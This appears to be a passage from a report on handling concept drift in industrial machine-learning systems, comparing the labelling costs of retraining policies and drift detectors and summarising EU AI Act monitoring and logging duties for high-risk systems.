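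The choice of detector affects how much time technicians spend labelling data. In a hypothetical plant, a model makes one prediction an hour, or 8,760 a year. A technician needs ten minutes to label each prediction, and each retraining uses 500 labels.

| Policy | Labels a year | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain every month | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| Retrain after three alarms, with a detector that needs every label | 8,760 | 1,460 |
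| Retrain after three alarms, with a detector that needs 0.6% of labels | 1,553 | 259 |

Retraining after alarms costs more than monthly retraining if the detector needs a label for every sample. The cheapest policy uses CDSeer, but it might respond slowly because CDSeer's window of 1,000 samples covers about six weeks at one prediction an hour.

Evidence from factories is scarcer. Trat (2026), in *Robust Concept Drift Handling for Industrial Applications*, combined several detectors with several models that adapt to drift to predict how long steps take in a forging company and how long furniture deliveries take. Compared with simpler approaches, this method reduced the prediction error by up to 44 per cent for the forging steps and up to 61 per cent for the deliveries. These are the largest improvements over any of the alternatives, so the usual benefit may be smaller.

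### Legal duties after deployment

The European Union's AI Act (2024) generally treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Article 12 requires the system to be able to log events automatically, and Article 26 requires operators to monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. These requirements were due to apply to such systems from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025.

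The three articles do not mention sensor calibrations or replaced parts. In the tank example, logs kept for only six months would not go back as far as the thermometer's last calibration.
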